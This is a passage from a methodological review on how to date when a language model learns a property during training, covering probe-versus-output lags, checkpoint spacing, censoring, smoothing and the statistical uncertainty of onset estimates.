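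The definition of "learned" affected one of the study's main conclusions. Billa also tracked RankMe, an estimate of how many dimensions a network's activations effectively occupy. RankMe fell early in training and then recovered. Billa checked whether its low point came before the models learned the three hardest tasks, which were addition, multiplication and finding remainders. The table shows how often it did under each definition.

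| Definition of "learned" | Smallest model | Model with 85 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability a quarter of the way up | 0% | 0% |
| Log-probability halfway up | 100% | 22% |
| Log-probability three quarters of the way up | 100% | 78% |
| Log-probability 90% of the way up | 100% | 100% |
| At least half of answers right | 100% | 89% |

The change in the activations came first nearly always under a strict definition and never under a loose one. Switching to a continuous score did not remove the need for a threshold.

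Log-loss also penalizes overconfidence heavily. A probe that is right 95% of the time but always 99.99% sure has an average loss of 0.66 bits. A probe that is right 90% of the time and always 90% sure has a loss of 0.47 bits, so the less accurate probe gets the better score. Fresh probes often have thousands of activations but only hundreds of examples, which encourages overconfidence, especially when the fitting procedure does little to discourage large weights. The log-loss curve therefore partly reflects how researchers fitted the probes. Accuracy and log-loss come from the same predictions, so plotting both takes almost no extra work. A bend that appears in both curves is less likely to come from the scoring.

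### When outputs lag behind activations

The competing scores discussed so far were computed from the same predictions. Onset dates can differ more when one comes from a probe and the other from the model's own output. The study by He and colleagues compares these two in the most detail.

Their simplest test used 320 prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" because the subject, "keys", is plural. A linear probe used the activations that feed the readout to predict whether the subject was singular or plural. For the outputs, the team checked whether the model scored the singular or plural verb form higher. Chance is 50% for both measures. They ran similar tests on other kinds of sentences.

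| Model and sentences | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Outputs, step 512 | Outputs, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, simple | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-6.9B, varied second noun | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-6.9B, "herself" or "himself" | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1B, simple | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-1B, relative clause | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

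With a threshold of 0.9, subject number in the simple sentences appears by step 512 in both models when measured with the probe, and later when measured from the outputs. In Pythia-6.9B, the output measure had already risen by step 1,000, the next checkpoint in this comparison, so the data can't show how long the lag was. The gap is widest in the last row, where the prompts resemble "The author that admires the senators". On these prompts, the model preferred the wrong verb form 78% of the time, while the probe identified the subject's number every time.

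The lag doesn't appear in every case. For the choice between "herself" and "himself", the probe had barely improved by step 512. At step 2,000, the probe reached 0.85 and the outputs were at 0.90.

The lag is possible because a probe and a readout use the activations differently. The readout holds a row of numbers for each token. The model scores a token by multiplying the final activations, h, by the token's row, w, and adding up the products. Its choice between the two verb forms therefore depends only on the sign of

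h · (w_are − w_is)

A probe can read h along any direction that separates singular from plural, but the model can read it only along the difference between these two rows.

For example, suppose h has two numbers and equals (0.1, 1) after a plural subject and (0.1, −1) after a singular one. If the difference between the rows is (1, 0), its dot product with h is 0.1 in both cases. The model always predicts "are" and is right half the time, although a probe that reads the second number would be right every time. If training shifts the difference to (1, 0.2) without changing the activations, the dot products become 0.3 and −0.1, and the model gets both cases right.

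A lag could thus end because the readout changed, the activations changed, or both. To separate these possibilities, He and colleagues combined the activations from one checkpoint with the readout from another. On general text, later readouts often lowered the next-token loss. For Pythia-1B's activations at step 256, the readout from step 1,000 lowered it by 1.50 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). But only 2.3% of the tokens in this test were English, and on those the same swap raised the loss by 0.73 nats.

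At step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, none of the intermediate readouts tested beat chance on the simple sentences. A slow readout therefore doesn't fully explain the lag in subject number. The activations probably also had to change before a readout could use the information.

He and colleagues tested the readout's role more directly by varying its learning rate. They trained all the models, each with 31 million weights, from the same initial weights on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. The probe and the model each had to identify which of four frequency classes, from common to rare, the next token belonged to, rather than subject number. At steps 256 and 512, the gap between probe and model was largest with the slowest readout and smallest with the fastest. The gap closed at step 2,048 for the slowest readout and step 1,024 for the others, but these dates are coarse because most checkpoints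 were at powers of two.

The final losses of these models differed by at most 0.06 nats. A setting that hardly affects the finished model can therefore change a date based on outputs by a factor of two. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the readout. The earlier layers learn from errors that pass back through it, so their activations changed too. The readout also held about 42% of the weights in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the readout's learning rate may matter less in larger models. From step 2,048 on, the models' own outputs outperformed the probe in every run. The probe was therefore missing some of the available information, and the order of the gaps is more reliable than their size.

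Onset dates estimated from a model's outputs also depend on which output researchers score. By the end of training, Pythia-6.9B preferred the correct verb form to the incorrect one in 75% of sentences like the one about the author and the senators, but the correct form was never its top prediction among all tokens. With a threshold of 0.7, this ability has an onset if researchers score the choice between the two forms, but not if they score the top prediction.

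### Probes and outputs on eight tasks

Billa's experiment covers more tasks and has closely spaced checkpoints, one every 100 steps for the first 10,000. Small transformers learned eight tasks together: copying, reversing and sorting digits, comparing numbers, deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, addition, multiplication, and remainders. At the last checkpoint before each model learned a task, the probe scored higher than the model's outputs in every case, across five model sizes.

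Some of the gap comes from the scoring, because only the model had to get the whole answer right. Applying the whole-board calculation to characters instead of squares gives a rough correction. The last column below shows the corrected values for the smallest model, using two or three characters for addition and five for the other tasks.

| Task | Model, whole answer | Probe, per character | Probe, whole answer (estimated) |
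|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Sorting five digits | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Reversing five digits | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Copying five digits | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The gap for addition largely disappears, while the gaps for the other three tasks remain wide. The odd-or-even test has a different problem, because its answer is the word "ODD" or "EVEN". If the probe's score covers every letter, a probe could guess the first letter at random, get the rest from the spelling, and score 86%. Billa's probe scored 87% on the smallest model, so it may have read nothing about the bits.

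The comparison also selects checkpoints where the model has not yet passed 50%, which guarantees a low output score but does not limit the probe's score. Using the same rule to date the onset in both curves, with both scored on whole answers, would be a fairer test of which came first.

### Whether the probe learns the task itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might solve the task using raw information that the network merely passes along. In that case, its early success would reflect the probe's learning rather than the network's. Keeping the probe linear limits this risk but doesn't remove it. Pythia-6.9B supplies 4,096 activations per prompt, and He and colleagues had only 320 simple prompts, so even a linear probe could fit almost any labels on the prompts used to train it.

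They kept all prompts with the same subject noun together when splitting the data, so the test nouns never appeared during fitting and a probe could not succeed by memorizing that "keys" is plural. Probes given shuffled labels stayed below 0.56, and probes given only the prompt's words or random numbers stayed near chance.

The simple prompts still leave a shortcut. The second noun, such as "cabinet", is always singular, so any plural noun in the prompt reveals a plural subject. The prompts with a varied second noun remove this shortcut, because the two nouns differ in number in 966 of 2,000 cases. The probe still reached 0.95 on them by step 512, so the early date for subject number very likely reflects something the network had learned.

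The same controls rule out such a claim for other tasks. In one, the prompt is a short story with two names, and the correct continuation is the name of the person who receives an object. The probe scored 0.93 on this task at step 0, so its early lead over the outputs shows little about training. In another, the model had to name the greater of two numbers. The probe scored 0.86 before training and 1.00 after it, while the finished Pythia-6.9B chose correctly only 63% of the time. Individual numbers appeared in both the training and test prompts, so the probe could have learned a value for each number and compared the values itself. The gap therefore doesn't show that the model encodes which number is greater but fails to express it, and He and colleagues don't claim that the model encodes the comparison.

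Controls of this kind can show that the network contributed to the probe's success, but not that it uses the information. He and colleagues have some evidence that Pythia-1B uses subject number at step 1,000. They identified eight directions in the readout that carry the choice between verb forms and removed them from the model's activations. This removed at most 1% of the activations' overall length, yet the accuracy of the model's outputs fell from 0.78 to 0.50. The same test would be uninformative at step 512, because the outputs were at chance even before the removal.

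## How checkpoint spacing and smoothing move the date

Researchers can measure any score only at steps where someone saved a checkpoint. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so He and colleagues could not determine how long the outputs of Pythia-6.9B lagged behind the probe. Smoothing a curve before applying an onset rule can also move the date.

### Onsets that fall between checkpoints

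The example curve reaches the 0.7 threshold at step 3,578. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, a researcher would measure 0.662 at step 3,000 and 0.725 at step 4,000, and would report an onset of step 4,000. The two scores show only that the curve crossed the threshold between those steps. Statisticians call this interval censoring.

| Checkpoints | Last score below 0.7 | Reported onset | Delay |
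|---|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 steps | 3,000 | 4,000 | 422 |
| Powers of two | 2,048 | 4,096 | 518 |
| Every 5,000 steps | 0 | 5,000 | 1,422 |

On a rising curve without noise, the reported date is never too early. If the crossing is equally likely to fall anywhere between two checkpoints, the date is late by half the gap between them on average. With checkpoints at powers of two, the gaps grow during training, and the delay can approach half of the reported step.

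Coarse spacing can also give different curves the same date. Curve B reaches 0.7 at step 2,887, about 700 steps before the example curve. Checkpoints every 1,000 steps separate the two, but the other schedules in the table give them the same date. Spacing can also exaggerate differences. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, onsets at steps 3,990 and 4,010 are recorded as 4,000 and 5,000. Reblitz-Richardson used that spacing and reported onsets of step 5,000 for compositional pairs and step 6,000 for syntax pairs. Even without noise, the true crossings could be anywhere from a few steps to nearly 2,000 steps apart. Reporting the interval, such as "after step 3,000 and by step 4,000", shows this uncertainty.

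Researchers who need a single number can interpolate, usually by drawing a straight line between the scores on either side of the threshold. For the example curve, this gives step 3,603 with checkpoints every 1,000 steps and step 3,644 with checkpoints every 5,000, both close to the true step. Interpolation works here because the curve rises fairly steadily between checkpoints. If accuracy had instead jumped from 0.5 to 0.95 somewhere between steps 3,000 and 4,000, the line would give step 3,444 wherever the jump occurred. The estimate also depends on the axis. Between checkpoints at steps 2,048 and 4,096, interpolation gives step 3,642 on a linear axis and step 3,513 on a logarithmic one.

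A fitted line can also place an onset between checkpoints. Aoyama and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 million tokens in the later part of their runs. This spacing might explain why raising the batch size from 128 to 512 moved the onset of induction heads earlier by less than their law predicted. With a batch size of 128 and contexts of 1,024 tokens, the fitted onset was about 970 updates, between checkpoints at about 763 and 1,526 updates. An onset of 1,350 updates would have matched the law and also fallen between those two checkpoints.

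### Runs that never cross

Some runs end before the score reaches the threshold. Statisticians call these runs right-censored. The onset would have come after the last checkpoint, if at all. This is common in studies of grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found that, in settings where grokking was barely possible, whether a run grokked within its 150,000-step budget could depend on chance.

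Leaving out runs that never cross the threshold makes onsets look too early. Suppose a researcher trains five networks under each of two settings, all for 50,000 steps. Under the first setting, three networks cross at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, and two never do. Under the second, one crosses at step 10,000 and four never do. The average crossing is at step 20,000 for the first setting and step 10,000 for the second, so the second looks faster even though most of its networks never crossed.

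*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) reports the average over successful runs and the number of successes. It also reports a restricted mean, which includes every run and counts any that had not crossed by 50,000 epochs (passes through the training data) as crossing at 50,000. In the invented example, the restricted means are 32,000 and 42,000 steps, and the setting with more successful runs has the earlier one. The restricted mean depends on the cut-off, so it can be compared only between studies that use the same cut-off.

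If runs stop at different steps, the Kaplan–Meier estimator can use each run for as long as it lasted. It estimates the share of runs that have not crossed. At each crossing, it multiplies that share by the fraction of runs still under observation that did not cross. Suppose one run crosses at step 10,000, one stops at step 15,000 without crossing, one crosses at step 20,000, and one reaches step 50,000 without crossing. The uncrossed share is 3/4 after step 10,000 and 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 after step 20,000. A simple count would give 2/4 because it treats the run that stopped at step 15,000 as if it had kept training without crossing. The method assumes that runs stop for reasons unrelated to their onset, which is false if researchers abandon runs that look unpromising.

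Kaplan–Meier treats every crossing date as exact, while Turnbull's estimator can also use crossings known only to fall within an interval. It starts with a guess at how onsets are distributed, splits each run among the periods when it could have crossed in proportion to that guess, and adds up the shares to get a better guess. It repeats this until the distribution stops changing. A run that never crosses has an interval with no upper end. If all runs share the same checkpoints and the same length, counting the crossings between each pair of consecutive checkpoints gives the same answer, so the estimator is mainly useful for combining runs with different schedules.

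### What the public checkpoints can resolve

Researchers who study large models usually depend on checkpoints that others have released. *Pythia* (2023) explains that its team added the earliest checkpoints when it retrained its models, so that others could study the start of training. The research institute AI2 released checkpoints of the first OLMo models every 1,000 steps, and its *OLMo* repository lists at least that many for OLMo-2. He et al. compared these with other suites, including SmolLM3.

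| Models | First checkpoint after step 0 | Later checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Step 1 (2 million tokens) | Doubling up to step 512, then every 1,000 steps |
| OLMo-7B, first release | Step 1,000 (4 billion tokens) | Every 1,000 steps |
| OLMo-2-7B | Step 150 or earlier | At least every 1,000 steps |
| SmolLM3 | Step 40,000 (94 billion tokens) | Every 40,000 steps |

A gap of 1,000 steps between checkpoints is 1% of the training so far at step 100,000, but all of it at step 1,000. Wide spacing early in training led Aoyama and colleagues to leave OLMo out of their study of induction heads. Its first trained checkpoint was at 4 billion tokens, and earlier work had found that these heads form between 64 million and 3 billion tokens. Pythia has six checkpoints in that range.

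The released OLMo checkpoints may start early enough to show when induction appears. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* dated the ability to continue a repeated sequence in OLMo-1 to 12 billion tokens, well inside the released series. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, puts the first induction heads in a later model, OLMo 1B-0724, at about 10 billion tokens, although one of the paper's tables counts a head as present at 2 billion, the earliest checkpoint. Whether a series starts too late can depend on how strong or numerous the heads must be to count as having appeared.

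For OLMo-2 1B, AI2 later repeated the start of training from the same initial weights and saved more checkpoints. AI2 cautions on its *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* page that the repeat run may differ slightly from the original, because training large models is not deterministic. The two runs share checkpoints only at steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. A finer date from the new checkpoints therefore applies to the repeat run, and the original model's date might differ slightly.

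Many public checkpoints help only if researchers test them. Xu tested about ten each from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, to compare induction heads with attention sinks (heads that direct most of their attention to the first token). By step 3,000, Pythia had at least three induction heads, and more than 10% of its heads had become sinks. The previous checkpoint tested was step 512, so the two changes could have come in either order. Xu attributes the tie to the spacing and does not take it as evidence of a single transition.

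Pythia has public checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000 that could narrow this gap. In a separate check in the same paper, one head was far above the induction threshold at step 1,000. Measuring sinks at those two steps might settle the order.

The gaps also make it hard to judge how sudden a change was. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that were sinks rose from 7.4% at 117 billion tokens to 70.3% at 264 billion, the next checkpoint tested. Xu calls this a sharp transition and describes the rise in OLMoE, from 3.5% at 20 billion tokens to 42.2% at 104 billion, as gradual. Yet the average rates are nearly the same, at 0.43 percentage points per billion tokens in OLMo and 0.46 in OLMoE. The OLMo rise is steeper only on a logarithmic axis, at 54 points per doubling of tokens compared with 16 for OLMoE. The share in OLMo could have risen much faster than average for part of that interval, but we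 can't tell from two scores. The two checkpoints are 70,000 steps apart, so if AI2 kept to its usual spacing, there are dozens of checkpoints between them.

### How smoothing moves a jump

More checkpoints do not always improve a date, because each noisy score is another chance to cross the threshold by luck. Suppose the noise in each score on the example curve has a standard deviation of 0.02. The chance that some score reaches 0.7 before the true crossing at step 3,578 is about 3% with checkpoints every 1,000 steps and 72% with checkpoints every 100 steps. Smoothing reduces the noise by combining neighboring scores, but it also mixes scores from before and after a change.

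Suppose a score jumps without noise from 0.5 to 0.95 at step 10,000, and the onset threshold is 0.6. Smoothing replaces each score with the average over a window of steps. If p is the share of the window that lies after the jump, the smoothed score is 0.5 + 0.45p, which reaches 0.6 when p is 0.222. For a window 4,000 steps wide, that happens when the window ends at step 10,889. A centred average dates the onset to the middle of the window, step 8,889, which is 1,111 steps early. A trailing average, which uses only the current score and earlier ones, dates it to the end of the window, which is 889 steps late.

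Gaussian smoothing is like a centred average but gives nearby scores more weight, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Exponential smoothing looks only backwards:

new smoothed score = α · (current score) + (1 − α) · (previous smoothed score)

The influence of old scores fades gradually. When checkpoints are closely spaced, the smoothed curve has completed a fraction 1 − e^(−s/τ) of its rise s steps after the jump. A smaller α gives a larger τ and therefore a slower rise.

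| Smoothing | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.725 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred average, 4,000 steps | 1,111 early | exact | 1,556 late |
| Gaussian, σ = 1,000 steps | 765 early | exact | 1,221 late |
| Trailing average, 4,000 steps | 889 late | 2,000 late | 3,556 late |
| Exponential, τ = 2,000 steps | 503 late | 1,386 late | 4,394 late |

Every method in the table also makes the jump look gradual. The raw curve goes from 20% to 80% of its rise in a single step. After smoothing, the same rise takes 2,400 steps with either average, 1,683 with the Gaussian and 2,773 with exponential smoothing.

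Smoothing shifts the crossing of a gradual curve by a different amount than that of a sudden jump. The centred average moves the example curve's 0.7 crossing only 134 steps, from step 3,578 to step 3,711. Using the same smoothing on every curve can therefore change the order of onsets. Suppose a second property jumps from 0.5 to 0.95 at step 3,800, after the example curve has crossed 0.7. The centred average moves the second property's crossing to step 3,578, so it appears to come first. The trailing average also reverses the order.

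Smoothing can also cause errors near the start of training, where a centred window has no earlier scores to include. If accuracy jumps at step 1,000, a window centred on step 0 and cut off there covers steps 0 to 2,000 and averages 0.725, which puts the onset at step 0. Another problem is that windows with a fixed number of checkpoints cover different numbers of steps when the spacing varies. On Pythia's schedule, five checkpoints centred on step 512 run from step 128 to step 2,000, while five centred on step 100,000 run from step 98,000 to step 102,000.

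Smoothing can also let a single faulty score satisfy a sustained-crossing rule. If one faulty probe scores 0.95 and its neighbors score 0.5, a trailing average over four checkpoints stays at 0.6125 for four checkpoints in a row. That would satisfy a rule that requires three successive scores above 0.6. A running median, which takes the middle score in each window, would remove the outlier and preserve a clean jump.

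### Filters and onset times in brain recordings

Neuroscientists have argued for years about the same problem in EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They estimate how soon after a picture appears the signal differs between, say, faces and other objects. A low-pass filter removes fast fluctuations from the signal, much as smoothing does for a checkpoint curve.

In *Four common conceptual fallacies in mapping the time course of recognition*, VanRullen (2011) simulated 50 recordings in which activity switched on at a random time between 150 and 180 milliseconds. Applying a common low-pass filter made the average signal appear to start at 100 milliseconds. VanRullen advised researchers who study onsets to analyze unfiltered data.

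Widmann and Schröger (2012), in *Filter Effects and Filter Artifacts in the Analysis of Electrophysiological Data*, replied that much of the error came from a badly designed filter. Better filters reduced it to about 4–12 milliseconds. The simulated signal was also unrealistically clean, and with realistic noise, filtering can reveal signals that researchers would otherwise miss. Rousselet (2012), in *Does filtering preclude us from studying ERP time-courses?*, tested real recordings and found that low-pass filtering barely changed most onsets. He recommended causal filters, which use only past data and so cannot make an effect appear earlier than it occurred. Like a trailing average, though, they delay the signal. The delay may also differ between parts of the signal, which can disrupt their order, according to *Filter-Based Phase Shifts Distort Neuronal Timing Information*.

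Studies that train classifiers on brain activity at each moment are the closest parallel to probe curves. In *Anticipatory attention is a stable state induced by transient control mechanisms*, a classifier's accuracy at identifying which of three cues a person saw was above chance before the cue appeared. The researchers attributed this to a filter that kept only fluctuations below 6 cycles per second. *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance* found that narrow filtering gave the most accurate classifiers, even though it makes their timing harder to interpret. Choosing the smoothing that gives the cleanest curve could therefore make an onset date less accurate.

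### Adding checkpoints or smoothing

If the interval around an onset is too wide for the question being studied, smoothing can't narrow it. Researchers need more checkpoints, and they can save effort by testing a coarse set first, then testing more between the two checkpoints where the score crosses the threshold. In a new training run, spacing checkpoints by a constant ratio keeps the relative error the same throughout training. To date any onset between steps 100 and 100,000 to within 10%, researchers need about 74 checkpoints if each is 10% later than the one before. Evenly spaced checkpoints would have to be 10 steps apart, which would take about 10,000.

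If the checkpoints are close together but the scores are noisy, a larger test set or several probes per checkpoint will reduce some of the noise without mixing scores from different steps. Widmann and Schröger also prefer collecting more trials to filtering. Smoothing is reasonable when noise remains and the window is much narrower than the rise. That comparison is hard to make from the smoothed curve alone, because smoothing widens the rise.

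Reporting the unsmoothed date as well lets readers see how much the smoothing matters. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and accuracy jumps at step 10,000, a centred average over five checkpoints would date the jump to step 9,000, when the raw accuracy was still 0.5.

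## How uncertain an onset date is

Noise in an unsmoothed curve can move the estimated onset earlier or later. For a simple threshold rule, the likely size of this error follows from the shape of the curve.

### From score error to date error

If the measured scores are slightly too high, the curve reaches the threshold too early. A steep curve limits the shift, because it passes through any small range of scores quickly. On a logarithmic step axis, the shift is the error in the score divided by the slope, which gives

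standard error of log onset ≈ (standard error of accuracy) / (slope in log time)

With natural logarithms, a standard error of 0.10 means that the onset is typically off by about 10%.

The slope of the example curve in log time is 0.9 · f · (1 − f), where f is the completed share of the rise. At a threshold of 0.7, f is 0.444 and the slope is 0.222. With 400 independent test items, the standard error of accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400), or 0.0229. Dividing this by the slope gives a standard error of 0.103 for the log onset. Dividing and multiplying the onset step, 3,578, by e^(1.96 × 0.103) gives a 95% interval from about step 2,920 to step 4,380.

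| Threshold | Onset | Standard error of accuracy | Slope in log time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2,138 | 0.0245 | 0.156 | 1,570 to 2,910 |
| 0.7 | 3,578 | 0.0229 | 0.222 | 2,920 to 4,380 |
| 0.8 | 5,657 | 0.0200 | 0.200 | 4,650 to 6,880 |
| 0.9 | 11,314 | 0.0150 | 0.089 | 8,100 to 15,700 |

The date is least precise at the 0.9 threshold, even though the score is most precise there, because the curve is so flat. The formula understates this uncertainty because it doesn't account for the curve flattening further. Reading directly off the curve at accuracies 1.96 standard errors below and above 0.9 gives an interval from about 8,600 to 18,300 steps.

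Four times as many test items would halve the standard error. At a threshold of 0.7, 1,600 items would narrow the interval to about 3,230 to 3,960. These figures assume that the items are independent, so positions from the same Othello game would narrow the interval less.

### Crossings by chance

The formula describes how far noise moves a single crossing. A first-crossing rule also gives noise a new chance at every checkpoint.

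Suppose a network has no representation of a two-valued property at any of 20 checkpoints, and the onset rule asks for a score above 0.55. With 400 items, the standard error at chance is 0.025, so 0.55 is two standard errors above chance. A single score exceeds it about 2.3% of the time. If the errors at different checkpoints are independent, the probability that at least one of m scores exceeds the threshold is

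1 − (1 − α)^m,

where α is the probability for one score. Nalborczyk and Bürkner, in *Precise temporal localisation of M/EEG effects with Bayesian generalised additive multilevel models*, give the same formula for repeated significance tests. Here it gives 37% for 20 checkpoints and 90% for 100. (These figures use the normal approximation. An exact count for 20 checkpoints gives about 33%, because a score of exactly 0.55 doesn't exceed the threshold.)

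First-crossing rules are biased towards early dates because noise can push a score over the threshold too soon, and later low scores don't change the recorded onset. Setting the threshold well above chance prevents false onsets in a network that has learned nothing, but noise can still cause an early crossing while scores are rising.

Requiring a sustained crossing makes false crossings much less likely when the errors are independent. In the same example, the chance of three successive scores above 0.55 is about 0.02%. However, the requirement also delays the estimated onset. Just after the true crossing, each score is above the threshold only a little more than half the time, so with closely spaced checkpoints, three in a row above the threshold may take a while to appear.

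Researchers who study animal learning have used a stricter version of this rule. MIT software for analyzing behavioral experiments dates learning to the first trial at which there is 95% certainty that the subject performs above chance for the rest of the experiment.

Correlated errors weaken the protection from requiring three crossings in a row. Researchers usually test every checkpoint on the same items, so if those items happen to be easy, all the scores will be too high. In the extreme case where the errors at all 20 checkpoints are identical, the chance of any false crossing falls to 2.3%, but a false crossing lasts for the whole run, so requiring three in a row makes no difference. If the errors at neighboring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.8, a chance crossing is followed by another at the next checkpoint about 43% of the time, compared with 2.3% if the errors are independent.

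Using new items at each checkpoint would make the errors more independent, but it would also add noise to comparisons between checkpoints. It is usually better to keep the same items and account for the correlated errors when estimating the uncertainty.

### Repeating the whole procedure

The standard error formula works for a threshold on a smooth curve, but it doesn't cover sustained crossings, fitted knots or smoothing. A bootstrap can handle all of these. It creates new datasets by drawing from the real one with replacement, so that some observations appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the onset for each. The spread of the resulting dates estimates the uncertainty.

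For a checkpoint study, the bootstrap has to draw separately at each level at which chance enters:

1. Draw training runs with replacement.
2. For each run drawn, draw from its probe seeds with replacement.
3. Draw test items with replacement, keeping related items together (whole Othello games, for example).
4. Recalculate the checkpoint curve, apply any smoothing and use the onset rule.
5. Record the date, or record that there was no onset by the end of training.
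6. Repeat about 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In step 3, the same draw of items has to be used for every checkpoint, because a new draw for each one would destroy the correlation between their errors. If all the runs share a test set, the same draw should also be used for every run. Otherwise the analysis would treat an error common to all the runs, such as one caused by an unusually easy set of items, as if it averaged out across runs.

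Step 5 keeps repetitions without an onset, because dropping them would make the interval end too early. If more than 2.5% of the repetitions have no onset, the interval has no upper limit.

Resampling only the test items doesn't capture the uncertainty from which examples were used to train the probe. To include it, researchers have to resample the training examples too and refit the probe each time. They should divide the data into training and test sets before resampling, because otherwise copies of the same example can end up in both sets and inflate the probe's score.

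Researchers already use this kind of bootstrap for brain recordings. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, simulated EEG data from groups of people who each completed many trials. He resampled people with replacement, then trials within each person, and repeated the entire onset calculation 2,000 times. With fewer trials per person, individual onsets became noisier and the bootstrap distribution widened. In some cases, the distribution was not centered on the original estimate, which is a sign that the estimate is biased.

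A bootstrap over training runs reflects only the variation among the runs in the data. With one run, every resample is that run. With three runs, there are only ten distinct resamples, and on average one resample in nine consists of the same run three times, so the interval is a rough guide at best.

### Probe seeds and training runs

A study with one training run can still fit hundreds of probes. Suppose researchers train R runs and fit P probes on each. Leaving aside errors from shared test items, the variance of the average log onset is

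(variance between runs) / R + (variance between probe seeds) / (R · P)

With one run, adding probes shrinks only the second part, and nothing in the data shows how large the first part is.

Recent work on Othello illustrates why researchers can't guess from the probes how uncertain an onset date is. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, October 2026) compares transformers trained on standard Othello and on simpler variants. In one variant, players may place a disc next to any of their own discs, and trapped discs still flip. The team trained models from three seeds for each set of rules, and for some models they also refitted the linear probe with six to ten probe seeds.

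They used a skill score to measure how well the probe read the board. The score is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing each square's most common state. They also used the probe to edit the activations, then scored from −1 to 1 how well the predicted moves matched the edited board.

| Measure | Standard deviation over three training seeds | Change from refitting the probe |
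|---|---|---|
| Probe skill, standard rules | 0.003 | at most 0.0007 |
| Probe skill, adjacent placement | below 0.0005 | at most 0.0007 |
| Editing score, standard rules | 0.015 | at most 0.016 |
| Editing score, adjacent placement | 0.245 | at most 0.016 |

Refitting the probe changed the editing score by at most 0.016 under either the standard or the adjacent-placement rules. Retraining the model had a similarly small effect under the standard rules but a far larger one under the adjacent-placement rules. A researcher who only refitted the probe could not have detected this difference.

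Much of the 0.245 arises because Brodjian and colleagues selected the best-performing layer and edit strength separately for each seed, and the selections differed. When they held the settings of the main run fixed, the standard deviation fell to between 0.05 and 0.07, still several times the effect of refitting. They reported the larger figure because it reflects the variation expected from repeating the full procedure. Similarly, if a study picks the best layer before estimating an onset date, the bootstrap should repeat that selection in every repetition.

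These measurements come from models late in training, when probe skill has levelled off and runs have little room to differ. Runs may differ much more in the middle of the rise in skill, when the onset occurs. Three seeds are also too few to estimate the spread between runs well. If the values follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be from about half to six times the one measured.

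The best figures so far for onsets themselves come from Aoyama and colleagues, whose induction-head dates had standard deviations of 2% to 16% across seeds. If we take 16%, the total standard error for one run of the example curve is √(0.103² + 0.16²), or 0.19. This widens the interval at a threshold of 0.7 from 2,920–4,380 to about 2,460–5,200. Unlimited test items would narrow it only to 2,610–4,900.

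Researchers also cannot assume that a training method with consistent results on one measure will have them on another. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct answers. The share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49% across runs, while the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%, with a standard deviation 3.9 times as large. Feng and colleagues treat the training run, rather than the individual answer, as the main unit of analysis.

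The same study shows that runs with the same seed can give different results. Splitting the batches differently for the hardware changed only the rounding of the arithmetic, yet the share of admitted failures ranged from 19% to 85% over six configurations. Training by reward may amplify small differences more than ordinary language-model training does, so these figures do not translate directly into onset dates. But they suggest that variation attributed to the "training seed" can come from more than the initial weights and the order of the data. An average with a standard error will also describe the runs poorly if they fall into two separate groups, as the models of Zhao and colleagues did.

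### Four splits of one dataset

Reblitz-Richardson split the data for the compositional pairs in four ways and found onsets at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. The onsets have a mean of 5,500 and a standard deviation of 1,732, so the standard error of the mean is 1,732/√4, or 866. With only four values, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on each side of the mean, from about step 2,700 to step 8,300.

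The onset reported in the paper is step 5,000, which comes from averaging the four curves and then applying the threshold. Finding the onset of each curve separately and averaging those dates could give a different onset. At step 5,000, the averaged curve's accuracy was 0.709, just 0.009 above the threshold of 0.70. The standard deviation across the splits was 0.025, so the standard error is about 0.0125, which is larger than that margin.

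The interval is probably too narrow even for this one model. Each split used 160 of the same 200 sentence pairs to train the probe and the other 40 to test it, so any two splits shared most of their training data. A new set of sentences could move the onset more than these splits did. The t-interval also assumes roughly normal values, which is hard to check with four onsets that take only two values. Since all four onsets come from one training run, the interval doesn't measure how the onset would change if AI2 trained the model again.

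The paper places compositional meaning before syntax, which has an onset at step 6,000. The dates are too uncertain to support that order, because step 6,000 is well inside the interval for the compositional onset, and in two of the four splits that onset comes later. The syntax date comes from a single split, and Reblitz-Richardson notes that its dependence on the seed is unknown. If syntax onsets vary as much as compositional ones, the standard error of the difference is 1,732 · √(1/4 + 1), or about 1,940. The best estimate is then that syntax came 500 steps after compositional meaning, with a 95% interval from 5,700 steps before to 6,700 steps after.

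The evidence is stronger that the compositional property appeared after the other two. The onsets for moral words (step 1,000) and sentiment (step 2,000) are both below the interval and well before any of the four compositional onsets. Those dates also come from single splits, but they would have to be off by thousands of steps to reverse the order.

### What averaging does to a sudden change

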